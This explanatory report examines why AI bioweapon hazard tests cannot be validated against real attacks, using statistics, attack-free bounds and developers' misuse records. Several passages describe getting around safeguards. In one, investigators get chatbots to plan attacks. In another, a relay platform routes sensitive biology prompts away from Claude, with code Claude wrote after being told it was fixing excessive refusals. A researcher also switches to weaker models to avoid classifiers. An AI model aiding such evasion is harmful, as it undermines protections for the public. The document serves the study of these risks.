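# Validating AI hazard tests when no catastrophic attack has been observed

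## Why AI hazard tests have no outcome to be checked against

An AI hazard test assesses whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and research groups run these tests, many of which concern biological weapons. The tester asks a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) questions about a subject such as virology and compares its answers with those of trained scientists. Developers act on the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, records that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

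A hazard proxy is a test result that people use as a stand-in for the risk that an AI system will contribute to serious harm. People who use one assume that models with higher scores are more dangerous in practice. Nobody has checked that assumption by comparing scores with attacks, because the public record contains no mass-casualty attack to which AI made a material contribution.

Three biology tests come up often. The Virology Capabilities Test tests whether models can troubleshoot practical problems in virology laboratory work. LAB-Bench uses multiple-choice questions about everyday tasks in biological research, such as reading figures, searching the literature and working with DNA sequences. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of potentially hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security. All three score answers to questions, and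 none involves handling a sample.

### How employers validate a test

Suppose a company gives 200 applicants a written test, hires all of them whatever they score, and waits a year. Supervisors then rate each person's work. The company now has two numbers per person, a score $X$ and a rating $Y$, and can compute the correlation

$r = \mathrm{cov}(X,Y) / (s_X s_Y)$

where the numerator measures how far scores and ratings rise and fall together, and $s_X$ and $s_Y$ measure how widely each of them spreads. Job performance is the criterion here, meaning the real outcome that the test exists to predict. The degree to which scores forecast the criterion is the test's predictive validity. (Real companies mostly hire the people who score well, and so never find out how the others would have done. Statisticians have corrections for this, but the corrections still need some variation in the outcome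 to work from.)

If AI models take the place of applicants, $X$ is a model's score on a virology test and $Y$ is the number of catastrophic attacks the model helped bring about. As far as public evidence shows, $Y$ is zero for every model ever released. Then $s_Y$ and the numerator are both zero, so $r$ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An undefined correlation is not evidence for or against the test, whereas a correlation of zero would count against it, because it would mean that attacks happen and scores don't help predict them. Testing a hundred more models would leave $r$ undefined, because $Y$ would be zero for them too.

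Evaluators therefore rely on other kinds of evidence. One is a substitute criterion, an observable outcome that they use in place of the missing one, such as success in a laboratory trial. Another is construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended capability. A test can have high construct validity and still be a poor predictor of attacks. For example, a virology test might measure skill at troubleshooting experiments very well, even though that skill has little to do with who manages to carry out an attack.

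### From a score to casualties

Listing the steps from a test to the harm it stands for makes it easier to judge how far apart they are: a model's score, what a user can do with the model, an attempted attack, a successful attack, and casualties.

| Link in the chain | What anyone can observe |
|---|---|
| From a model's score to what a user can do | Researchers can measure this in trials on harmless tasks, though not on a real weapon |
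| From what a user can do to an attempt | Developers and security services see some attempts; people who run downloaded models on their own machines are much harder to see |
| From an attempt to a successful attack | No public case of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack; a few older attacks, made without AI, give indirect evidence |
| From a successful attack to casualties | Indirect evidence only, from those older attacks and from natural outbreaks |

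Even the link that researchers can observe is weaker than it seems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that if a system correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard set, testers can expect it to do about as well on further questions from that set. Using the score to predict performance on real tasks, which do not come from the set, requires assuming that the test tasks are a good proxy for them.

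A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, because the tester may not have found how to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws on a cyber security test called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, working on Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with several. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and they see no way to establish an upper bound with present methods.

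Uplift is the difference between what a person can achieve with and without access to AI, so it depends on the user as well as the model. A model could answer every question on a virology test correctly and still give no uplift, either because the user could have found the answers in a textbook or because the user cannot apply them in the lab.

A model's knowledge score also does not establish what the model will disclose. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological material. They separately measured how much hazardous knowledge each model has, how well it resists an adversary who persists over many turns, and how usable its output is once it complies. Across the models, the three measures correlated only weakly to moderately, at between 0.33 and 0.56. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they give little support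 to treating any one measure as a summary of the others. Jin and colleagues also state that they measure potential harm. Actual harm also depends on the user's intent and the setting in which the model runs, and the study does not cover physical execution.

To connect a test score with any later step toward harm, an evaluator needs a threat model, which is an explicit account of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and what now stops them. A step at which most attempts would fail is a bottleneck. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has four steps, and that a novice without AI who reaches each step gets through it with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01. The chance of completing the plan is the product, 0.0036, or about 1 in 280. Model A raises the third probability from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the total to 0.0072. Model B leaves the third step unchanged but raises the last probability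 from 0.01 to 0.1, which increases the total tenfold to 0.036. A test that covers only the third step would rank A as more dangerous, although B adds nine times as much risk. Evaluators lack the evidence about attacks that they would need to establish whether a given test covers the bottleneck.

### Four obstacles

AI hazard tests cannot be checked against catastrophic attacks because none has been observed. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports an October 2026 speech by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. He described AI's potential to change the stakes on biological weapons as "Not yet realised", though he gave this misuse case the greatest weight, and said AI was already affecting cyber security. A first biological attack would make it possible to compute a correlation between test scores and attacks, but the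 result would depend almost entirely on how the one model involved ranked. A usable record would need many attacks, and by the time they had occurred, the models and tests in it would be long out of date.

Researchers also cannot produce the missing outcomes by experiment. An employer can hire a weak applicant and see how they perform, but nobody can ethically give a dangerous model to people who want to kill and count the deaths. Legal limits apply well before that point. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who merely publish what they find, may inadvertently breach national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Publication can also spread information that makes an attack easier. Researchers therefore often measure how much AI helps with benign proxy tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or culturing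 low-risk bacteria. The results can be informative, but these tasks are also stand-ins for real attacks, so a hazard test that agrees with them still depends on the argument that help with the proxy task indicates help with a weapon.

Even if an attack occurred and investigators found a long exchange with a chatbot on the attacker's computer, they would still have to decide whether the attacker could have managed with a search engine and a library. Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and without it, and an attack shows only one of the two. McCallum said that his service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, which shows that they used it but not how much difference it made. The same problem arises in cyber security, where incidents are plentiful. Bengio and colleagues observe that incident reports and threat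 intelligence rarely allow confident attribution, since a trend in attacks may come from AI or from something unrelated. Investigators could also miss the use of AI altogether. If an attacker ran a downloaded model offline, it might leave no trace, and the attack would then be recorded as one without AI.

The last obstacle is that developers act on the test results. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of protections, OpenAI switched on additional safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind added mitigations after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. If no attack follows from such a model, the safeguards may have prevented one, the model may never have been able to help, or nobody may have tried. The absence of attacks alone therefore cannot distinguish a successful warning from a false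 alarm. Doctors have the same problem when they treat every patient whom a test flags as high-risk, though they can at least look back at patients from before the treatment existed.

Misuse that a developer interrupts raises the same difficulty. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Blocking them was surely right, but it also means that nobody will learn what, if anything, would have come of the work. The most informative comparison would be with models that score highly and have no safeguards. Open-weight models come close, since anyone can download them and remove their protections. But as long as the count of attacks is zero for those models too, the comparison can't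 show whether scores predict attacks.

### The gaps that official assessments name

Bengio and colleagues say the main evidence gap, for both biological and chemical risks, is in translating demonstrated capabilities into estimates of risk. Testers have a good deal of evidence about what models can do but very little about their real-world effects. Comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and law and ethics limit what they can include. Chemical risks have had less attention than biological ones. Developers publish their results in varying detail and withhold some sensitive ones entirely. Most evaluations also test one tool at a time, whereas a real project might pass work between several AI systems.

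Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. If the direction of the bias were known, a cautious developer could adjust the threshold to compensate. The direction is disputed, largely because experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite think that most novices would still fail to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, in which case high scores on written tests would exaggerate the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge the importance of tacit knowledge and argue that safety assessments that rely on it, and on inadequate benchmarks, may create a false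 sense of security. Bengio and colleagues record a related disagreement over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly enables people with little prior knowledge. A record of attacks would help answer all of these questions. Trials can help answer some of them, but their results so far are mixed.

Later official statements suggest that the position has changed little since February 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, calls evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". Its executive summary says policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions but may get it only when it is too late to act. The panel also says existing safety tools often depend on limited testing data that companies choose to disclose, according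 to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The agreement between the two assessments counts for slightly less because Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel. MI5 is a separate source with access to secret intelligence, and McCallum's statement in October supports the same conclusion. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which will work with Britain's police and cyber agencies. If it succeeds, the government should know more about who is attempting what, though the public may learn little of it.

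## What the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks shows

At the end of November 2026 there was still no public case of a mass-casualty attack to which AI had made a material contribution. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, in that people who follow the subject closely still describe such attacks as a future possibility. Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026), a Brazilian news article of 29 November, treats AI-assisted biological weapons as a future danger, much as the head of MI5 did in October. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, writes that an attacker still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI has not removed those barriers. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, urges governments to build defences before such weapons become "demonstrably effective". Panjabi and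 Guerra both want governments to act, and a real attack would strengthen their case, so the fact that neither cites one is some evidence that none is publicly known.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* comes closest to stating explicitly that no AI-enabled mass-casualty attack has occurred. It finds no public evidence that an AI agent has by itself started a biological weapons project, obtained materials or released a pathogen, but this doesn't cover people who use AI as a tool. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) distinguishes risks that have already caused considerable harm, such as criminal misuse, from catastrophic risks whose triggers researchers do not yet understand well. However, its catastrophic risks are mainly about losing control of AI systems, so the distinction is only loosely relevant to attacks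 by people.

### What would count as a counterexample

A counterexample would be an attack that killed or injured many people and that, without AI, would have failed, done much less harm or never begun. Plans and demonstrations do not qualify. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators showed that safeguards can fail, but they did not carry out an attack. It is also not enough that an attacker talked to a chatbot first. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases in which lone extremists did so, but for each one somebody would still have to show that the chatbot's help enabled the attack or made it much more harmful.

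"Many people" needs a threshold, and the choice affects which attacks count. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That attack would count if the threshold were a hundred casualties, but not if it were a hundred deaths.

AI's role is harder to judge when a group was already killing people without it. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), reports that University of Cambridge researchers interviewed militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using chatbots to make their explosives more powerful. If one of those devices killed a crowd, AI might have raised the death toll, but outsiders would struggle to say by how much. So the claim that no AI-enabled mass-casualty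 attack has happened is much firmer for biological weapons than for bombs.

Even in biology, an attack could have gone unrecognised. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in a passage reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, judges that the United States is "still not fully ready to determine responsibility for the next biological attack". If the pathogen already circulates in nature, investigators might not realise that the outbreak was deliberate. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that governments often classify the relevant data, particularly data on how states use AI.

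SecureBio, a research group that builds biology tests for AI models, guesses in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that the first offenders will be people who could almost have managed without AI and got a little extra help from it. That would make the first real case even harder to recognize, and experts may well argue for years about whether AI made the difference.

### What zero attacks in four years can rule out

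Zero events still carry some information, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Treat attacks as independent events that happen at a constant yearly rate $\lambda$. The probability of seeing none in $T$ years is

$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$

To get an upper bound on $\lambda$, find the rate at which so long a quiet period would have had only a 5% chance:

$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$, so $\lambda = -\ln(0.05)/T \approx 3/T$

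Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it, for instance, to bound the frequency of a side effect that no patient in a drug trial has had.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which makes $T$ about four years and the bound about 0.75 attacks a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in any given year is 53%. The absence of observed attacks since 2022 therefore does not rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that an attack is more likely than not each year. If investigators would recognise only half of all AI-enabled attacks as such, the bound doubles to 1.5 a year. The true rate could still be far below 0.75, because a rate of zero would also produce four years without an attack.

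Most serious disagreement concerns much lower rates. Take 0.3% and 1.5% a year, figures that experts gave in a forecasting survey for the risk of a human-caused epidemic without and with a certain advance in AI. The difference matters a great deal for policy: over twenty years the chance of at least one event is about 6% at the lower rate and 26% at the higher one. To see how far a quiet record favours the lower rate, divide the probability of the record under one hypothesis by its probability under the other:

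$\dfrac{e^{-0.003T}}{e^{-0.015T}} = e^{0.012T}$

After four years, this likelihood ratio is 1.05. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 51%. The ratio reaches 2 after 58 years and 20, a common benchmark for strong evidence, only after about 250 years, when nobody will be using today's tests or models.

The record does count against much larger claims, as the table shows.

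| True rate (attacks a year) | Chance of no attack in four years | Chance of no attack in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 0.001% | 5% |
| 1 | 2% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 90% |
| 0.015 | 94% | 98.5% |
| 0.003 | 99% | 99.7% |

Anyone who predicted in 2022 that chatbots would cause an attack every year was almost certainly wrong. The absence of attacks also rules out some combinations of claims. A 2023 study by Soice and colleagues, in which small groups of students without scientific training questioned chatbots, suggested that language models would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible". If the models of 2023 had already done this, and several people a year were both willing and able to use that access, there should have been several attacks a year. There were none, so at least one of those assumptions is false, but the absence of attacks alone does not show which.

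Warnings that specify a time frame will be easier to score. In September 2026 Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that develops AI tests, told The Irish Times that he and his colleagues anticipated, among other possibilities, "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". He said "potentially" and gave no probability. If he had said 50% and no such incident happened by September 2027, his credibility would halve relative to that of someone who had thought one nearly impossible, which is a real but modest penalty.

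### Why the effective exposure is shorter than four years

The calculation above assumes the same rate for every year since 2022. If the rate changes over time, the absence of attacks limits only the sum of the yearly rates, to about 3. If the rate was zero for three years and 2 in the fourth, there would still be a 14% chance of no attacks in all four years. The relevant $T$ is therefore the effective exposure, the time during which such an attack could have happened and been detected.

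Capable models are recent, to begin with. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), evaluations clearly showed that its models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Sceptics gave a similar account of the earlier years. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published studies and concluded that the language models and biological design tools of that time posed no immediate risk. So for much of the period, people who worried about future models and people who doubted the whole idea both expected quiet, and the quiet does not favour either. (Novices are a partial exception, since Anthropic could not rule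 out in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would help them.)

This reasoning is somewhat circular. Anthropic knows that its older models were weak because it tested them, but the dispute is about whether such tests track real danger. An evaluator who uses test scores to estimate the exposure cannot also use the attack record from the same four years to check those scores.

Preparation also takes time, so an attack that somebody began planning last month with last month's model would not have happened yet. The length of this delay is uncertain. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist quoted in Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, thinks the step from a credible design to a working virus could take only weeks to months. But a plan has other steps. Anthropic describes a researcher working on avian influenza who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The company did not assert that the researcher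 intended harm, and it judged that the research plan was still in its very early phases.

Safeguards also affect how much evidence a year without an attack provides. The year counts in full toward an estimate of how often attacks happen with the present safeguards in place. But a capability test is meant to measure how dangerous the underlying models are, and for that purpose a year in which filters stopped half of the would-be attackers counts as half a year.

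Suppose sufficiently capable models have been available for 18 months and an attack takes 12 months to prepare. Only attacks begun in the first six months could have happened by now, so $T$ is 0.5 years and the bound rises from 0.75 to 6 a year. If safeguards stopped half of the attempts, the bound on the rate without safeguards is 12 a year, which excludes none of the rates in the table above.

These inputs are invented, and safeguards in particular may have had less effect than the example assumes. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological tools, which design proteins or genetic sequences, in which only 3% had any safeguards. They also cite a study in which 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open source. Filters on commercial chatbots can hardly explain why people have not misused these tools.

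### Low intent and other explanations of the quiet

One explanation for the absence of attacks is that AI does not yet help at the steps where attackers fail. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, takes roughly this view. According to Enikos's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting, he considers the net effect of models like Claude on today's biosecurity risk relatively limited.

Another explanation for the absence of attacks is that the people who could carry one out almost never want to. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year (an invented figure) and every attempt succeeded, there would be an average of 0.03 attacks a year. If AI enlarged the pool to 300,000 people with the same rate of intent, the average would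 rise to 0.3, but the chance of a year without an attack would fall only from 97% to 74%. A hazard test could therefore have correctly detected the increase in capability even if no attack followed that year.

If AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks have been absent because AI gives no practical help, they may remain absent for as long as that is true, however many people want to carry one out. If they have been absent because few people have the intent, the risk rises in proportion to the number of people able to attack, and a single determined person or group could carry one out without any change in the models. People who gain the ability through AI may also differ from those who spent ten years training as biologists. They might be more likely to want to do harm, or less persistent.

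There is little direct evidence about intent. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes users who asked several companies' chatbots about making biological weapons, but people familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether the users were really trying to make them or testing the chatbots. Typing a request takes far less effort than a year of laboratory work, so even if many people are willing to ask AI for deadly pathogens, as Noahpinion holds, fewer may be willing to make them. Anthropic observes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because skilled users can present their work as ordinary research. Developers can therefore most easily identify the users who are least likely to succeed.

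Trials, intelligence work and interviews with extremists might help to separate these explanations, which the attack record alone cannot do.

### Whether survivors see a biased record

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. No civilisation will ever find in its own history an event that killed everybody. For attacks of that kind a clean record is guaranteed, whatever the risk was, and on one common view it is no evidence of safety at all. (Philosophers dispute how to reason in this extreme case.)

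Observer selection has a tiny effect on the bound for attacks that leave observers alive. Let $q$ be the share of attacks that leave somebody to record them. Among worlds that still contain observers, the chance of an empty record is $e^{-q\lambda T}$, so the upper bound on $\lambda$ becomes $3/(qT)$. If $q$ is zero, there is no bound, but if 99 attacks in 100 leave survivors, the four-year bound rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. An attack that killed ten million people would leave billions alive to investigate it. Selection effects are therefore a reason for caution about claims of human extinction, but they can be ignored for nearly everything else that hazard tests concern, where short exposure and missed attribution matter far more.

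### "They warned us, and nothing happened"

Sceptics can reasonably place less trust in people who said an attack was likely. Warnings about AI and biological weapons date from at least 2023, and governments and companies have spent money and restricted access in response, but no attack has come. Someone who gave a 50% chance of an attack in each of four successive years implied only a 1 in 16 chance of seeing none. Peppin and colleagues also had evidence beyond the absence of attacks. They pointed out that the 2023 student study had no comparison group using only the internet, and that later studies with such a group found no statistically significant benefit from the models of the time.

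Even if the loudest warnings were wrong, it does not follow that the risk is negligible. Most careful warnings concern attack rates of a few per cent a year or less, or models that did not exist until recently, so four years without an attack are what we should expect if those warnings are right. Noahpinion calls "I don't believe AI can kill us until we actually die" a foolish attitude to risk management. SecureBio likewise warns that certainty may come only after a catastrophic attack.

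That reply has a weakness, because it would work equally well for any danger, including imaginary ones. If no period without an attack, however long, could count against a warning, then the warning can't be tested, and the sceptic's argument is not at fault. People who issue warnings should give a rate, a date or some earlier sign to expect if they are right.

Panjabi describes an example from 2023, when avian influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had agreed beforehand that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unusual, and advised against alerting the president. Finding nothing was informative because they had checked for a sign they had chosen in advance. For AI, he proposes watching for events such as a person without advanced training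 using AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgment, or an order to a DNA supplier for a dangerous sequence that AI had generated.

Such precursors should be more common than attacks. If there were 50 precursors for every attack, annual attack rates of 0.3% and 1.5% would imply 0.15 and 0.75 precursors a year. The likelihood ratio after $T$ years without a precursor would be $e^{0.6T}$, which reaches 20 after five years instead of 250 years. This assumes that somebody would notice the precursors, and that the ratio of 50 to 1 is known and holds under both hypotheses. Nobody has established such a ratio for biological attacks, and with no attacks to count, it would have to come from theory or from data on other kinds of violence.

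## Recorded misuse, and the case of cyber attacks

AI companies are well placed to watch for precursors to an attack, because some of the people who want help with a weapon ask for it through the companies' own services. If such requests became more common as models scored higher on hazard tests, evaluators would have some evidence that the scores track danger, even without an attack. The companies have published almost no numbers for biology. They have published more on cyber attacks, which also happen often enough for researchers to compare test results with real crimes.

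### How developers find misuse

Developers usually rely first on classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of a prohibited task. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the service passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic also lists offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards) among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

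A flagged request can start an investigation. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic's staff looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and government authorities what it had found, but the platform's operator was back within days.

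Anthropic described this and four other biological cases in its September 2026 threat report, which covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of typical misuse. It withheld the names of institutions and countries, and it did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The closest it comes to a count is about 35 distinct research efforts, found in a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for misuse, but Anthropic does not say how many, and it gives no earlier month for comparison. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of possible misuse of its services for biological weapons.

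The five cases show that working scientists want to use these models for research that could also help a weapons programme. Five selected cases and one month's sweep are not enough to tell whether such use rises with test scores.

### What a count of cases measures

Suppose a company did publish yearly figures. The number of recorded cases $R$ would depend on three things:

$R = A \times m \times d$

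Here $A$ is the number of attempts at misuse, $m$ is the share that takes place on monitored services, and $d$ is the share of those attempts that the monitors detect. The table gives invented figures for one year and for two possible versions of the next.

| | First year | Next year, with better detection | Next year, with users moving elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
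| Share on monitored services | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Detection rate | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 60 | 120 | 60 |

Better detection can double the number of recorded cases even if attempts to misuse AI stay the same. If users move elsewhere, attempts can double while the number of recorded cases stays flat. Someone who sees only the recorded cases would get the trend in attempts wrong both times.

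The share on monitored services can also fall because detection improves. After its customers complained about blocked requests, the platform in the virus case began sending sensitive biology prompts to more permissive models from other companies. Its developers wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, after being told it was fixing excessive refusals. Anthropic's figures would then omit the redirected requests, and the decrease would look like a success for Anthropic's safeguards.

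Safeguards also distort comparisons between models. The researcher who consulted Claude about avian influenza did all that work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked it on the stronger ones. With one exception, which concerned copying the model's abilities, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Those models have stronger safeguards, some are closed to the general public, and they have been available for less time. An evaluator who compared each model's hazard score with its recorded misuse might therefore find the fewest cases among the highest-scoring models. That pattern would not count against the tests, because it would result from differences in access and safeguards.

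The detection rate depends on what Anthropic is looking for. In two of the five biological cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic banned those users for evading its regional restrictions. All five cases involved people who had evaded such restrictions, so Anthropic might never have noticed a scientist doing the same work from a permitted country.

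A count of recorded misuse also includes false alarms. Suppose 100,000 life scientists use a service and ten of them are working on a weapon. Investigators catch five of the ten and wrongly suspect one in every thousand of the others. They record about 105 cases, of which five are real. If the number of weapon-makers doubles the next year, the total rises only to about 110, a change that would be easy to miss. Anthropic's refusal to assert intent suggests that this problem arises in practice, since even a long investigation may not establish what a scientist intends.

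It is also unclear what to count. One account in the biological cases was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Elsewhere in the report, one group of freelancers in Russia who were building a drone swarm had nine accounts, and used eight of them only for ordinary work. A trend in banned accounts could reflect only a change in how resellers package access.

### What developers cannot see

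Open-weight models are the largest gap in records of misuse. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, points out that once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer monitor or moderate their use of it, or withdraw access. $m$ is therefore zero for all attempts to misuse such models.

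Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. So if a new capability appears first on a monitored service, developers may have a year or less when they can see most of the people who use it. After that, a fall in recorded misuse might mean only that people have switched to open-weight models.

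Some people use both kinds of model. Anthropic describes someone in China who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences while running another model on an internal network. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software had already built an offline simulation toolkit by the time Anthropic banned the group. In both cases the company saw only part of the project and could only guess at the rest. Attackers who steal a customer's access keys are also hard to detect, because their activity appears under the customer's name. Under a "zero data retention" arrangement, such as the one the virus platform used, the provider does not keep the content of requests for later review.

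The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Weber, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Strategic Risks, who wants companies to limit the most capable biological tools to trusted researchers. Anthropic favours something similar. This might well reduce the risk, but it would change who appears in the record, so figures from before and after the change would not be comparable.

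### A year of banned cyber accounts

There are many more recorded cases of cyber misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each user's actions against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

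Models improved over the same year, so this looks like the pattern we would expect if the hazard tests were valid. The gap is also too large to be chance if the accounts were split roughly evenly between the two halves. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could raise the higher-risk share even if the attackers stayed the same. Suppose there were 500 higher-risk and 500 low-risk attackers in each half. If Anthropic caught 20% of the higher-risk group and 40% of the low-risk group in the first half, it would have caught 100 and 200 accounts, so a third would be higher-risk. If it then caught 50% of the higher-risk group and still 40% of the low-risk group in the second half, it would have caught 250 and 200, and the higher-risk share would be 56%.

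To explain the whole rise, detection of higher-risk users would have had to improve about two and a half times relative to detection of other users. That is a lot for one year, and a mixture of better detection and real change seems more likely. Guru and colleagues point to a modest shift in what people asked for, from preparation towards work inside a victim's network. Searching for user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common, while phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving away access) fell by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16. Better detection of intruders could also have produced some of this shift.

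The sample also includes only accounts for which investigators had enough detail to assess the techniques, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the same work. People who did more with the model probably left more detail, so the sample may overrepresent them.

Another limitation is that the risk score is itself a proxy. It adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score fairly high without a known victim. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that they could notice someone who had built working malware (malicious software) before that person used it. They state that their scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". The figures suggest that users' behaviour became more worrying by Anthropic's own standards,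 but they don't include a count of successful attacks to compare with a model's test results.

### The phishing wave that did not come

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked at whether phishing attacks surged after the release of ChatGPT, as might have been expected given several studies showing that language models write effective phishing emails. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that collects its own reports, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. The group's figures then stayed roughly stable.

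Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. Phishing gangs needed cheap domains, and attacks fell when the free ones disappeared, despite the new writing tools. They also suggest that researchers may have tested the wrong skill. Cormac Herley, whose work they cite, argued in 2012 that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Those scammers would have no use for a model that writes flawless prose, even if it did well on a test of persuasive writing.

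Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more broadly that risk depends on how often people use a capability and how much damage they do with it, and that a capability test covers only part of the first factor. Attackers will adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before. Phishing emails seemed to meet all the conditions for adoption, yet observed use remained low. Lukošiūtė and Swanda do not claim to know why, but allow that adoption may just have been slow.

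The phishing figures count reported attacks but not how many victims each one caught, so AI could have made the emails more effective without making them more numerous. The models of 2023 were also weak by the standards of 2026. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers could compare a demonstrated AI capability with a public count of the harm it was expected to increase, and the count did not rise accordingly.

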